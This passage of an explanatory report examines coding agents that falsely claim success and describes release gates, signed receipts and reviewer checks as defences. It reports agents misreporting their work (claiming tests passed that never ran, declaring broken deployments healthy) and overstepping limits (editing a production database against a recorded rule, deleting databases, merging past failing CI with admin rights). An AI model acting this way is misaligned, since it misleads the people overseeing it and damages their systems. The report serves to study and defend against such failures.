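A feature can stop working without leaving the error message that a crash usually does. Five days after its launch, the concert program stopped working again because of two incompatible edits. One made the database return times as text, and a later one made the program expect another type of value. The program kept running every minute but found no shows it could use, so it did nothing.

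Two days of concerts passed before anyone noticed that no shows were going live. The feature had no test or alert, and the logs showed no errors. Even an ordinary error alert would not have fired, because zero shows going live looks the same as an evening without concerts unless you know that a show should have started.

A half-finished build can also run without errors. If an agent leaves the discount field out of a checkout page, the shop still takes orders and the server reports no fault. The omission may go unnoticed until a customer complains that they can't use a voucher.

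An agent can also remove the evidence of whether its repair worked while trying to help. On 2 April, the app still listed a concert as scheduled after it had begun. When Meiklejohn told the agent that the show was under way, the agent changed the status by hand in the production database, against a rule it had on record. That corrected the listing, but the show had been the only live test of the agent's repair to the program, so nobody could now tell whether the repair worked. The same function broke three more times that night.

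### Which incidents fit this failure

The clearest examples of false passes come from Meiklejohn's project, where one person builds an app with coding agents and keeps a log of what goes wrong. In one entry, the agent claimed that the local tests had passed, but the only recent run was on a different branch.

The redesign with 543 passing tests also fits this pattern, except that Meiklejohn merged it himself. The agent had taken a screenshot, looked at it and declared the work finished. The black rectangle came from an invalid colour code in an image, and the cards didn't respond because a reused component silently dropped their links. Meiklejohn writes that one tap on the page would have exposed the faults. He had to revert the release, and delivering what the first pull request had promised took five pull requests, including the revert.

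The concert program is a less clear example of a false pass. Meiklejohn doesn't say which checks the agent ran before the launch, so there may have been no result for it to misread. But the feature had no test, and any belief that it worked was unsupported.

Meiklejohn's log suggests that such cases are common in his project. It gained 22 incidents in one week of spring 2026 and 34 in the next. In 11 of the first week's incidents and 16 of the second's, the agent had said that something worked and the user found that it didn't. The share stayed near half even though Meiklejohn added 52 automated safeguards during those two weeks. In an earlier count, 31 of 64 incidents involved shipping without testing. The counts are rough because they come from a single project and rely on the agent to log its own incidents.

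The best-known accidents, including Replit's agent deleting Jason Lemkin's database in July 2025, were not false passes. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* says Lemkin had earlier accused the agent of inventing data and reports and of "lying about our unit test". The unit test complaint resembles a false pass, but his posts don't establish whether the agent had misread a result or made one up. After the deletion, Replit's chief executive promised to separate development databases from production ones automatically.

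Accounts conflict about the December 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, in which Amazon's AI tool Kiro reportedly deleted an environment. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reports that the outage lasted 13 hours and was one of at least two that month involving Amazon's AI tools. Landymore, in *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, adds from the same Financial Times report that the tools had the same permissions as a human operator and that nobody had required a second person's approval.

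Amazon blames its access controls and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It says the interruption affected Cost Explorer, which tracks cloud spending, and that no customers asked about it. Amazon calls the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

According to Landymore, Amazon had earlier told the newspaper that user error was the cause "in both instances". Amazon's two replies are compatible if the other event happened outside AWS. In the newspaper's account, an agent made a destructive choice with nobody in a position to stop it, while in Amazon's, someone had set up the access controls badly. Neither account mentions a check that anyone wrongly believed had passed. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

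In early 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a website's live systems and database in a similar way. Nolan reports that a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which systems were real, and Claude Code erased the production system instead of some duplicates. Grigorev recovered the data with Amazon's help. He concluded that he had removed the safety checks himself by letting the agent make and carry out the changes from start to finish.

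Several outages of Amazon's shopping site in March 2026 are also doubtful examples. Nolan reports that an internal document listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before staff met to discuss the incidents. Amazon says none of the outages involved AI-written code. In one, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

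Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports on a survey suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. That category is much wider than outages caused by false passes, since a bug can cause an outage even when everyone reads the test results correctly.

As of December 2026, no major public outage appears to have been confirmed as the result of a coding agent's false pass. Companies rarely publish their agents' session logs, so such an outage could be publicly reported as an ordinary bug.

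### Two precedents without AI

People and conventional software have made the same kinds of mistakes. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update was a data file with new rules for detecting attacks. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis of August 2024 explains how the file passed its checks.

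The rules in the file could refer to 21 input values, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything for the 21st value, so the program had never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a specific value there. The validator, which checked such files before release, was written on the assumption that all 21 values would be available, so it passed the file. On customers' computers, the program tried to read a value beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

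People read the validator's result correctly, but the result was wrong because the validator had checked the file against a description of the program that didn't match the real one. CrowdStrike's preliminary review names trust in the validator and earlier successful releases among the reasons for sending the file out. Loading the file on one ordinary Windows computer with the current software would very probably have exposed the fault.

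In the summer of 2012, a technician at the trading firm Knight Capital was supposed to copy new trading code to eight servers but missed one, according to an October 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review. Nobody realised that the eighth server still held the old code.

Knight's new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old trading function, and the eighth server still had that function. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth kept sending orders without registering that the customer orders behind them had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million.

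The staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which turned on the old function there too. They acted on a false belief about which version was at fault, much like the agent that reported production as "deployed and healthy" while the old process was still running.

Starting at about eight that morning, before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails with an error message that named the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

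## Setting up a release gate that the agent's word cannot satisfy

Knight Capital's 97 emails didn't stop anything because no software acted on them. Test results are just as weak a safeguard if they protect production only when an agent reads them correctly. With a release gate, a program outside the agent's control compares the recorded results with a fixed list of conditions. The agent can still misread a log, but that no longer determines whether the build goes out.

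Setting up such a gate takes six steps:

1. List the checks that every release must pass, in a place the agent can't edit.
2. Run those checks in a clean environment outside the agent's control.
3. Have the program that runs them write a receipt for each check, with the digest of the build.
4. Refuse to deploy if any receipt is missing, failed, unclear or outdated.
5. Deploy the same bytes that went through the checks, without building again.
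6. Give the production credentials to the deployment service, not to the agent.

### The list of checks and the place where they run

The list is meant to make a missing check visible. For the invented web shop, it would contain the type check, the unit tests and the trial start. For the agent that translated a library into Go, a gate with such a list would have found only two of the four results it required.

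An agent can usually edit any file in the repository, so the list and the script that runs the checks need stronger protection than ordinary code. Published standards don't always cover this. SLSA is an open standard for recording how software was built. Its *Build* document describes how to verify a build, and the threat model assumes an attacker who can start a build but can't write to the source repository. A coding agent routinely writes to the repository, and it may shorten a check script in good faith while fixing something else. The team can keep the list in a separate repository or require a person's approval for any change to it.

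Each entry that runs tests also needs a minimum number of tests. Otherwise the gate could accept an empty run like those that Mehtiyev and colleagues saw with the outdated test command. If the shop has 212 unit tests and the gate requires at least 200, an empty run can't pass, whatever its exit status. Only tests that ran should count, so that skipped tests can't help a run reach the minimum. Someone could still disable one important test without going below 200, so the team should also list by name the few tests that must never be missing.

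The runner, the program that carries out the checks, should start on a fresh machine, fetch the commit from the shared repository, install the tools and build the code itself. This rules out false passes that depend on the agent's machine, such as tests that rely on a file the agent forgot to commit or on an old build left in the output folder. The runner should also use the same operating system image as production. Meiklejohn's concert program failed because the production servers had no time-zone data, and a clean machine that had the data would also have hidden the fault.

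*We Let an AI Agent Say 'I Passed.' Was It Actually Good?* describes a small experiment by CircleCI, which sells a CI service. It shows that code can pass local tests and still fail CI. An agent built the game Snake ten times from the same instructions, and all ten versions passed their local tests. In five runs the agent never saw the CI results, and only one of those versions passed CI. In the other five, the agent saw the results after each upload and fixed all 12 failures, and every version ended up passing CI.

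The cause was trivial, as the agent had used single quotes where the project's linter required double quotes. The percentages mean little, since the experiment had ten runs on one toy program and came from a vendor that profits from the conclusion. But it still suggests returning the gate's reasons to the agent, which can often fix the fault and try again.

### What a receipt must contain

Many teams already have a simple form of receipt in GitHub, the service that hosts their code. A team can mark CI checks as required, and GitHub then blocks merging until they pass. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, they must pass on the latest commit. An agent therefore can't test its code, edit it and then merge using the old result.

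GitHub is more lenient and accepts "success", "skipped" and "neutral" as passes. If the shop's trial start depends on the build job and the build fails, GitHub skips the trial start, and the skipped job might not block the merge. GitHub recommends configuring such jobs to run even after an earlier failure. CircleCI had planned to report skipped jobs to GitHub as successes, but its *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* announces that CircleCI will report nothing for them, so that a required check has to run. A release gate should accept only "success".

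It also matters who wrote the result. GitHub's *Status checks* notes that anyone with write permission can set the state of any check in a repository. Coding agents commonly have that permission, so an agent that has misread a log could record its mistake as a pass. A team can prevent this by accepting a required check only from a particular GitHub App, a program registered with GitHub. Outside GitHub, a digital signature serves the same purpose if only the runner has the signing key.

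The receipt needs to include the build's digest as well as the commit identifier. SLSA defines a format for provenance, a signed record of how a build platform produced a build. The record identifies the build by its digest and can list the source commit among the inputs. It also identifies the platform and the run, with start and finish times.

Provenance doesn't show whether the tests passed. A separate format from in-toto, a framework for signed statements about software, has fields for the overall result and for the names of the tests that passed, failed or gave warnings. The gate can count the names instead of relying on a total. Combined, the two formats give a receipt like this one for the invented shop:

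```
build digest:   9c41...
source commit:  7e02...
check:          unit tests
outcome:        completed, exit status 0
tests run:      212
runner:         shop-ci, run 4471
finished:       14:05
```

The runner should fill in every field of the receipt. If the agent supplies the digest, it can copy the wrong one, and the receipt will then be for a different build. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) proposes going further, with a single fingerprint that covers the claim, the recorded sequence of events and the source version. A receipt attached from another run or version then fails verification because the fingerprint doesn't match.

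The gate can keep a record of the agent's statement as long as the statement doesn't count toward passing. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling payments to AI agents, gives a hypothetical example in which an agent repairs a payments service and reports "Issue resolved, no breaking changes." Signed CI records show that the agent had also added a library without permission. The customer's rule releases the fee only on evidence at least as strong as a signed CI run, so the agent's statement can't trigger payment.

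### The rule as a short program

A receipt has no effect until some program acts on it. In the words of SLSA, "provenance doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it." The inspection takes only a few lines:

```
required = {                  # check: minimum number of tests
    "type check":   0,
    "unit tests": 200,
    "trial start":  1,
}

function decide(build, commit):
    if commit is not the newest commit on main:
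        refuse "outdated commit"

    d = digest(build)         # computed here, never supplied
    if signed build record for d does not name commit:
        refuse "unknown build"

    for each check, minimum in required:
        r = latest receipt for (check, d, commit)
        if r is missing or not signed by the runner:
            refuse "no receipt"
        if r did not complete or r.exit_status is not 0:
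            refuse "no clear pass"
        if r.tests_run is missing or below minimum:
            refuse "too few tests"

    deploy d
```

The program deploys only if it reaches the last line, so a crash, a lost connection or an empty field stops the release. SLSA applies a similar principle to additions to its records, where deleting or ignoring an added field should never turn a refusal into an approval. A developer can test the whole gate this way by deleting each receipt in turn and confirming that the gate refuses every time.

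The first condition deals with changes other developers have made in the meantime. A pull request can pass its checks and still fail once it meets the current main code, as one of Meiklejohn's did. GitHub also allows a developer to merge an up-to-date pull request locally and push the result without running the checks on the merge commit. The gate therefore uses only builds the runner made from the main code after the merge. On a busy team, another commit may arrive before the checks finish, so the team could accept any commit newer than the version in production.

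The company MewDesign follows a similar rule, under which every approval and test result applies to one exact commit. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's agents plan, write, review and release changes to a commercial design product. In July 2026, an agent found a pull request whose code had changed about an hour earlier, after passing its tests. The CI results still showed green but referred to an earlier state of the branches, so the agent stopped and didn't reuse them.

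This is a single episode, and the system's main designer also did the analysis. Pang and colleagues report that five pull requests reached the stage before a test release; three went ahead and two stopped. These numbers show that such a system can work, but they don't measure how often it would let an outdated result through.

### The checkout example at the gate

In the invented example, the agent filtered out an error message and uploaded only half of an online shop. With the gate in place, its `deploy.sh` command would fail because the agent would have no login for the production servers. It could only push its commit and request a release.

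If the runner also runs out of memory, it produces no build, and the gate has nothing to deploy. If the runner has more memory, it may produce a complete build of the shop that passes all three checks. The gate then deploys that build, and the agent's half-written folder stays on its machine. Customers get a working checkout page even though the agent was wrong about its own preflight.

Other mistakes in the same release would meet different conditions:

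| What happens | What the gate finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The agent submits its own half-written `dist` folder | No signed build record for this digest | Refuse |
| The agent submits last week's complete build | The build record names last week's commit | Refuse |
| Somebody merges another edit after the checks | The tested commit is no longer the newest | Refuse |
| The test command points to an empty folder and a filter hides the error | Exit status 0, but no tests ran | Refuse |
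| The runner stops halfway through the trial start | A receipt without a completed run | Refuse |
| The agent leaves out the discount field, and no test covers it | Every receipt is in order | Deploy |

The gate needs the commit as well as the digest, because last week's build could pass the gate on its digest alone. That build passed every check a week ago, so it has valid receipts that match its digest. Only the commit shows that it lacks the checkout repair.

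### Gao's completion rule

For the repair experiments described earlier, Gao needed to decide when an attempt counted as complete. The rule works like a small release gate and has four conditions:

- The agent made at least one edit that the editing tool accepted.
- The agent ended its work by declaring the bug fixed.
- For each of two named checks, the latest receipt is a PASS for the digest of the final source code.
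- The two checks that the agent could see also pass after it has stopped.

Only the second condition depends on the agent's word, which can hold back an attempt but can't complete one without the other three conditions. That fits the AgentSWE audit, which found no false admissions of failure. A team could adopt the same arrangement, so that an agent can block a release by reporting that two tests still fail but can't advance one by reporting that all checks pass.

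The third condition excludes old results. A later failure replaces an earlier pass, and any edit changes the digest, so receipts for the previous code no longer count. The final run repeats the checks once the agent can no longer change anything. It would also expose a faulty late edit like those Hamdi and colleagues found, if one of the checks covers the fault.

The rule treats missing receipts and UNKNOWN results the same way as failures. The agent that broke Django's test runner and still claimed success had two UNKNOWN results, so its attempt doesn't count, and nobody has to work out what the agent believed.

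Across Gao's nine groups, 33 of 118 attempts met the rule. At least seven of the 33 were still wrong, and they came from three distinct patches. Two of these patches, the `flush()` repair and the faulty search for warnings, appeared earlier.

The third concerned sorting in Django. When Django sorts records by a related record, it uses that record's default order, such as highest rating first. While fixing a different sorting bug, Qwen deleted the line that returned this order, so the program sorted by the related record's ID instead. Both named test suites and all six final checks passed, but they did not include Django's existing tests for related records, which fail on this patch.

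Gao chose the tasks for their unusual mechanisms, so seven in 33 can't be taken as the error rate for such gates. Existing tests would have caught the warning and sorting faults, so a gate that requires the project's whole test suite would have blocked those patches. Catching the `flush()` fault would still have required a better test.

### Deployment and credentials

Once the gate approves a digest, the deployment service should fetch that exact build from storage rather than build again from the same commit. A second build may pick up a newer version of a library or run out of memory halfway, and the receipts would then describe a different build from the one deployed. The storage should also block overwrites, so that nobody can replace the build between the checks and the release.

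The service should then get the digest from the running program. Pang and colleagues learned this after a deployment address accepted a request and returned HTTP 200, a standard success code, before the program on the server had changed. The code confirmed only that the request had arrived. MewDesign now requires checks of the running version's identity and health, a search of the logs, and a short test of the service as a user would see it. The identity check would have shown the agent that reported production as "deployed and healthy" that the old process was still running.

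An agent with a production password can bypass the gate and deploy directly, and it may do so just because the gate is slow or its own log looks fine. The agent should work under an account that can propose changes and request releases, and only the deployment service should have the password. The account shouldn't have administrator rights either, since one of Meiklejohn's agents used such rights to merge code despite failing CI checks.

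GitHub offers this separation through environments, which are named deployment targets with their own rules and secrets. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, only jobs that refer to an environment can read its secrets, and if the environment requires approval, they must wait until a reviewer approves. The team can also bar whoever started a deployment from approving it, and can install a GitHub App as a further protection rule. The pseudocode above could run inside such an app.

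GitHub warns that jobs on a team's own runners don't run in an isolated container, even if they use environments. If the agent works on the same machine as the deployment job, the environment settings may not keep the two separate.

### Four places to put the rule

A team can write the rule "never deploy without passing checks" in the agent's instructions, build it into a script on the agent's machine, or enforce it in CI or in the deployment service.

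| Place | What it does well | How a false pass gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | Explain which checks exist and how to run them | The agent overlooks the rule or wrongly believes it has followed it |
| A hook, a script that runs before each upload | Reports a fault within seconds | Nobody installed the hook, or it checks different files from those in the upload |
| CI | Runs the checks on a clean copy and writes the receipts | The agent deploys by a route that doesn't pass through CI |
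| The deployment service | Controls the only route into production | The required checks are too weak, or the service itself has a fault |

Meiklejohn tried the first three in about three weeks. Every pull request needed a permit, a file that stated the scope and risk of the change and pointed to a second file with proof of testing. CI rejected any pull request without a permit. Soon an agent that had read and acknowledged the rule submitted one without a permit, so Meiklejohn expanded the instructions. He then wrote a hook to block such uploads, but it had to be installed separately in each copy of the repository, so he added an installer.

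Three more pull requests went wrong, each followed by another patch. Some had no permit or a broken one. In others, the hook had checked the working files instead of the ones the agent was pushing. Meiklejohn counted seven rounds in all, six of them patches on the previous patch.

Another pull request, with 23 commits, contained three more rounds. The hook now produced a new proof file before each upload but didn't check for uncommitted changes afterwards, so outdated proof reached CI while the local checks looked clean. Meiklejohn's next version did, but the hook had just changed the proof file, so the check always failed and nobody could upload anything.

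Most of these rounds trace back to the design decision to have the agent's side supply the proof and CI check that it was in order. If CI had run the tests and written the proof itself, the agent would have had no file to forget and no outdated copy to upload. Meiklejohn compares an optional rule to a height sign at a car park, and an enforced one to the steel bar behind it.

Instructions and hooks are still worth having because they can help an agent find a fault in seconds instead of waiting ten minutes for CI. But they don't protect production. CI should produce the receipts, and the deployment service should decide whether to release, because an agent can reach production only through that service.

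### What the gate costs

The most obvious drawback of a gate is delay. Meiklejohn's gate and CI took about ten minutes, which was too long when a faulty release left every page of his app blank during a live concert. He bypassed both and restored earlier versions directly on the hosting service. For emergencies like this, a gate needs to let an earlier build with valid receipts return to production without rerunning its checks.

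Strict rules also add waiting time when people are involved. At MewDesign, one change took almost nine hours from the written plan to a verified test release. Forty-two minutes after the plan appeared, someone approved it but added a few words to the required phrase, so the system didn't accept the approval. A valid approval arrived about two hours later. Pang and colleagues didn't measure how much of the nine hours was human work.

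Flaky tests, which sometimes fail although the code is fine, are a more persistent problem. Suppose each of the shop's 212 tests fails at random once in 1,000 runs. About 19% of good builds would then fail at least one test. If the runner repeats the whole set once after a failure, the gate rejects fewer than 4% of good builds. But repeating the tests also lets more bad builds through. A real fault that shows up in half of all runs has a 50% chance of passing the gate when one run is allowed and a 75% chance when two are allowed. The gate should allow few repetitions and keep the failed receipts, so that someone can find out whether the test or the code is at fault.

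The gate also needs upkeep. Someone has to raise the minimum test count when the project gains tests, approve lowering it when old tests are removed, and keep the runner's system in line with production. If nobody does, the team comes to expect the gate to refuse good builds and starts looking for exceptions.

An overcomplicated gate can stop everything. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopSkill*, tested a system that accepted an agent's work only if the identifiers for the task, the code, the report and the review all matched. Each agent had 30 minutes to repair a known bug:

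| Arrangement | Correct repairs |
|---|---|
| An ordinary coding agent | 14 of 20 |
| An agent with an independent reviewer | 11 of 19 |
| An agent under the strict control system | 7 of 19 |

Under the strict system, none of the 19 attempts reached final approval, so even the seven correct repairs would not have shipped. Eight failed because of the form of the report or its link to the code, and in several of these the agent had chosen the wrong digest. The comparison is only exploratory, because Zhao and colleagues cut the planned 140 runs to 60 after seeing early results.

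The practical lesson from Zhao and colleagues is to let ordinary software compute digests, file paths and identifiers while the model works on the code. In the pseudocode, the agent gives the gate only a commit and a request.

### What still gets through

Meiklejohn's blank pages came from a release that had met every condition, with a valid permit and proof that pointed to a real pass. An agent had added a small heart animation to the chat, with a mistake that crashed each page once it finished loading. The tests passed because they ran while the page was still loading and checked only that the progress symbol worked. A gate can catch only the failures its checks cover, and this one lacked a basic check. Meiklejohn later made CI fail whenever a page raises an uncaught error.

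The gate also inherits errors from the tools it relies on. If a test program returns zero for a failed test, as the old version of Catch2 did, the runner will sign a receipt for a pass. SLSA likewise relies on the build platform to run the build faithfully and record it correctly. A team can look for such faults by occasionally sending a deliberately broken build through the whole process to see whether the gate stops it.

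## Having a second agent or a person check the claim

In the checkout example, no test covered the discount field, so the gate deployed a build that lacked it. When part of a request has no automatic check, a second agent or a person has to compare the work report with the records, and often try the product too.

### Checking a report claim by claim

A mostly accurate report can contain one sentence that nothing supports, so the reviewer should take it apart:

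1. Split the report into statements that could each be true or false on their own.
2. For each statement, find the record that would establish it, such as a receipt, a command's full output or a screenshot.
3. Check that the record covers the same feature, version and conditions as the statement.
4. Reject every statement that has no such record.

A rejected claim may still be true, but the release can't rely on it until someone supplies the record or narrows the claim. Suppose the shop's agent adds the discount field and makes five claims in its report:

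| Claim | What the reviewer finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| All 212 unit tests pass | A receipt for this build's digest | Accept |
| Customers can enter a voucher | A screenshot from before the last edit | Reject until someone opens the current build |
| The discounted total is correct | A passing test with one product and one voucher | Accept for that case only |
| The page works on phones | Nothing | Reject |
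| A large image had made the page slow | Faster loading after the agent changed the image and two scripts | Accept the improvement, reject the cause |

Yang and colleagues recommend making such checks routine, since more than a third of the reports they sampled contained a bad claim. They would put the most effort into checking claims that a team relies on to decide what to merge or deploy. A wrong file count may do little harm, but a wrong claim that a fix is in the merged code can lead a team to deploy a faulty version.

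The reviewer should also keep the parts of the claim that are true. If an agent added tooltips in most of the places it listed, a good correction names any it missed and leaves the rest of the claim unchanged. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding an agent only for avoiding false claims would encourage it to leave things out.

### A second agent with the session records

A second agent can do much of this comparison. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector on GPT-6 Astra. It receives the complete report and the session up to that point, picks out the checkable claims and compares each with the records. Its instructions draw on the kinds of error the researchers had found in earlier reports. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

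The test used the 2,356 claims from 409 reports that they had already labelled. FaithDetector found 86.98% of the unfaithful claims (its recall), against 59.71% for the plain request. Of the claims it flagged, 90.93% were unfaithful (its precision), against 78.75%. For every 100 unfaithful claims, that works out as follows:

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 87 | 60 |
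| Unfaithful claims missed | 13 | 40 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 9 | 16 |

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the difference, while the plain request turned up no clear problem in the agent's summary.

One of FaithDetector's false alarms concerned `npm install`, a command that installs a JavaScript project's libraries. The agent said the command had created a file called `package-lock.json`. The file hadn't existed before, the command had succeeded, and the command normally creates this file. FaithDetector still flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. A reviewer can settle an alarm like this in seconds by listing the folder's contents.

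False alarms would make up a larger share of FaithDetector's flags if agents reported more accurately. The published rates imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful and that FaithDetector flagged about 2% of the faithful ones. If only one claim in 50 were unfaithful and both detection rates stayed the same, 5,000 claims would include 100 unfaithful ones and 4,900 faithful ones. The detector would correctly flag 87 of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flag about 110 of the faithful ones.

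The researchers who built FaithDetector also made the labels it was tested against. They acknowledge that the labels and the detector may share errors. Some of the detector's lead over the plain request may also come from applying the researchers' own definition of an unfaithful claim. All the sessions came from public repositories, so a company should try such a detector on its own reports before relying on these rates.

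### A fresh look at the finished work

A reviewer can also look at the result before reading the report. The best numbers on this come from agents that operate robots. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) set 30 tasks, such as building a row of dominoes or finding a hidden egg, for Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra. Each agent decided for itself when it had finished, and a separate program determined whether it had succeeded.

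In simulation, 26.0% of Claude Code's claims of completion and 21.8% of Codex's were false. Bai and colleagues then used GPT-6 Astra as a judge, giving it the task and the last camera images the agent had received before it said it was finished. The judge started in a fresh session without the agent's earlier reasoning.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that the judge recognised | 70.2% | 80.9% |
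| True completions that the judge confirmed | 95.4% | 98.7% |
| Claims that the agent made without looking again | 69.7% | 92.1% |

Sometimes the agent had noticed the fault. Codex built a row of dominoes and mentioned that a blue one had fallen, but still declared the task complete. The judge, which was the same model, saw the fallen domino and pointed out that the chain was broken.

The percentages don't apply to software. The judge's results cover only 23 of the 30 tasks, because Bai and colleagues left out six whose outcome was hard to see in a final image, such as playing a tune, and one that neither agent had solved. Many software faults are also hard to see in an image. A screenshot would show the black rectangle on Meiklejohn's redesigned site, but not that clicking the cards did nothing or that a shop charges some customers twice.

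The method applies here better than the numbers do. A reviewer can take the original request and open the current build before reading the agent's conclusion. For a discount field, that means entering a voucher, changing the basket and completing a test order. The reviewer can then read the report and check each claim against the records.

Checking more of the individual steps is a weak substitute. In another RUIBench experiment, software told Claude Code whether each grasp or placement had worked. Claude Code still claimed completion in 81.2% of its failed attempts, down from 87.5%, and its success rate didn't change. A robot can place every block securely and still build the wrong house, just as an agent can write code that passes every unit test but lacks the requested feature.

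### Reviewers that share the agent's errors

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family share training data and blind spots, so a second one may miss the same faults as the first. A reviewer that sees only the code can confirm that it is consistent, but not that it does what the developer wanted. The reviewer should therefore always receive the original request as well.

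Models also seem to judge their own work leniently. In the experiments in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated actions as safer and more correct when they believed the actions were their own. The effect was strongest for actions the model had just produced. This is a good reason to run the review in a new session and not to tell the reviewer that the work is its own.

Whether a different model does better depends on which one it is. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had two models write programs for 116 competition problems. A reviewer then read each program and could submit a corrected version, but it couldn't run any code. The table gives the share of correct programs:

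| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed its own programs, it repaired three and broke three. GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own and broke six. Review by the same model can therefore be worthwhile when the first attempt is often wrong. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three and broke 13.

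These reviewers rewrote code instead of judging claims about it, and they worked on short competition problems, which are unlike a release. Still, the broken programs are a reason to have the reviewer report faults without changing the code. If it changes the code, the receipts from earlier checks no longer count.

Reviews by two different models may catch more errors than two reviews by the same model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, but this wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from combining models.

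The data behind this comparison is also shaky. Song excluded one set of same-model reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. The remaining same-model records lack the model's original output. The study is therefore at most a weak argument for paying for a second model. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

### Reviewers that credit confident language

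An agent's closing message can sway a reviewer that should be looking at the records. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied cases in which an agent claimed success but the system's state showed otherwise. Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a customer service simulation in which an agent might tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the database contained no refund.

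Advani asked five language models to tell these false successes from real ones, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. No model scored above 0.65 under any of the instructions, and giving them the complete task specification didn't help. The models also judged failed runs more harshly when the agent admitted the failure than when it claimed success.

Hiding the final message from the judges slightly raised the scores of four of the five models, which supports looking at the product before reading the report. But it isn't a complete remedy. In a second set of tests, using AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps through code, the judges saw only the agents' actions and no closing message. They did no better, apparently because they took a long series of actions as a sign of success even if the agent had only read data and changed nothing.

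Advani's judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind the model in FaithDetector, so current models may resist confident wording better. They also gave a verdict on a whole run, while FaithDetector had to find evidence for each claim, which leaves less room for a general impression.

Advani also trained simple statistical programs to recognise false successes from word patterns. When allowed to flag a tenth of the customer service runs, one program caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best language model. Half of the program's alarms were false, and its accuracy fell when Advani moved it from airline to retail tasks. A team with many labelled reports could use such a program to choose which reports to read first, but it lacks the evidence needed to approve a release.

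### People tire of approving

A person can try the product and knows what the request was for, but attention runs out. In Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, the evidence concerns permission requests, in which a coding agent asks before it runs a command or edits a file. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions:

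- 47.7% said that they read the requests carefully.
- 33.6% said that they skimmed them.
- 20.6% said that they approved by default.
- 33.6% said that they had become less careful over time.

People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so the real figures may be worse. Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% user approval rate for Claude Code's requests. Most of those requests may deserve approval, but someone who nearly always clicks "yes" can easily miss one that doesn't.

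People supervising an agent can miss its overreach. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's authority. Letting people write rules in advance didn't help, partly because they set most of the rules to "ask" and so faced the same decisions later.

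The information in an approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information. For example, it showed a command that started a script but not what the script would do.

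Adding more approvals can make a release process less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets hundreds and has stopped reading by the time a dangerous one arrives. A reviewer with an hour a day can spend ten minutes on each of six releases, but only one minute on each of 60. Agents already produce changes faster than people can review them.

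*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic which suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. These users may be saving their attention for the moments that seem to need it, and a release process can help them do this.

The agent should tell the reviewer what the release changes, which claims have no record, and whether restoring the old version would undo any harm. A request like "Approve build 9c41?" leaves all of this out. An approval should cover only one version, as at MewDesign. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since those approvals may just reflect fatigue.

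### Which releases need a person

Yang and colleagues want a responsible reviewer to make the final decision on deployment even when a detector has checked the report. If a person must approve every small release, fatigue will soon weaken the safeguard. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) proposes quick review for routine updates and closer scrutiny for changes to authentication, cryptography, infrastructure or the release pipeline. It adds that nobody yet knows whether developers would find ways around such a system.

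A workable rule can use the release's reversibility (whether restoring the earlier build would undo the harm from a fault) and its reach (how many users or other systems the fault could affect).

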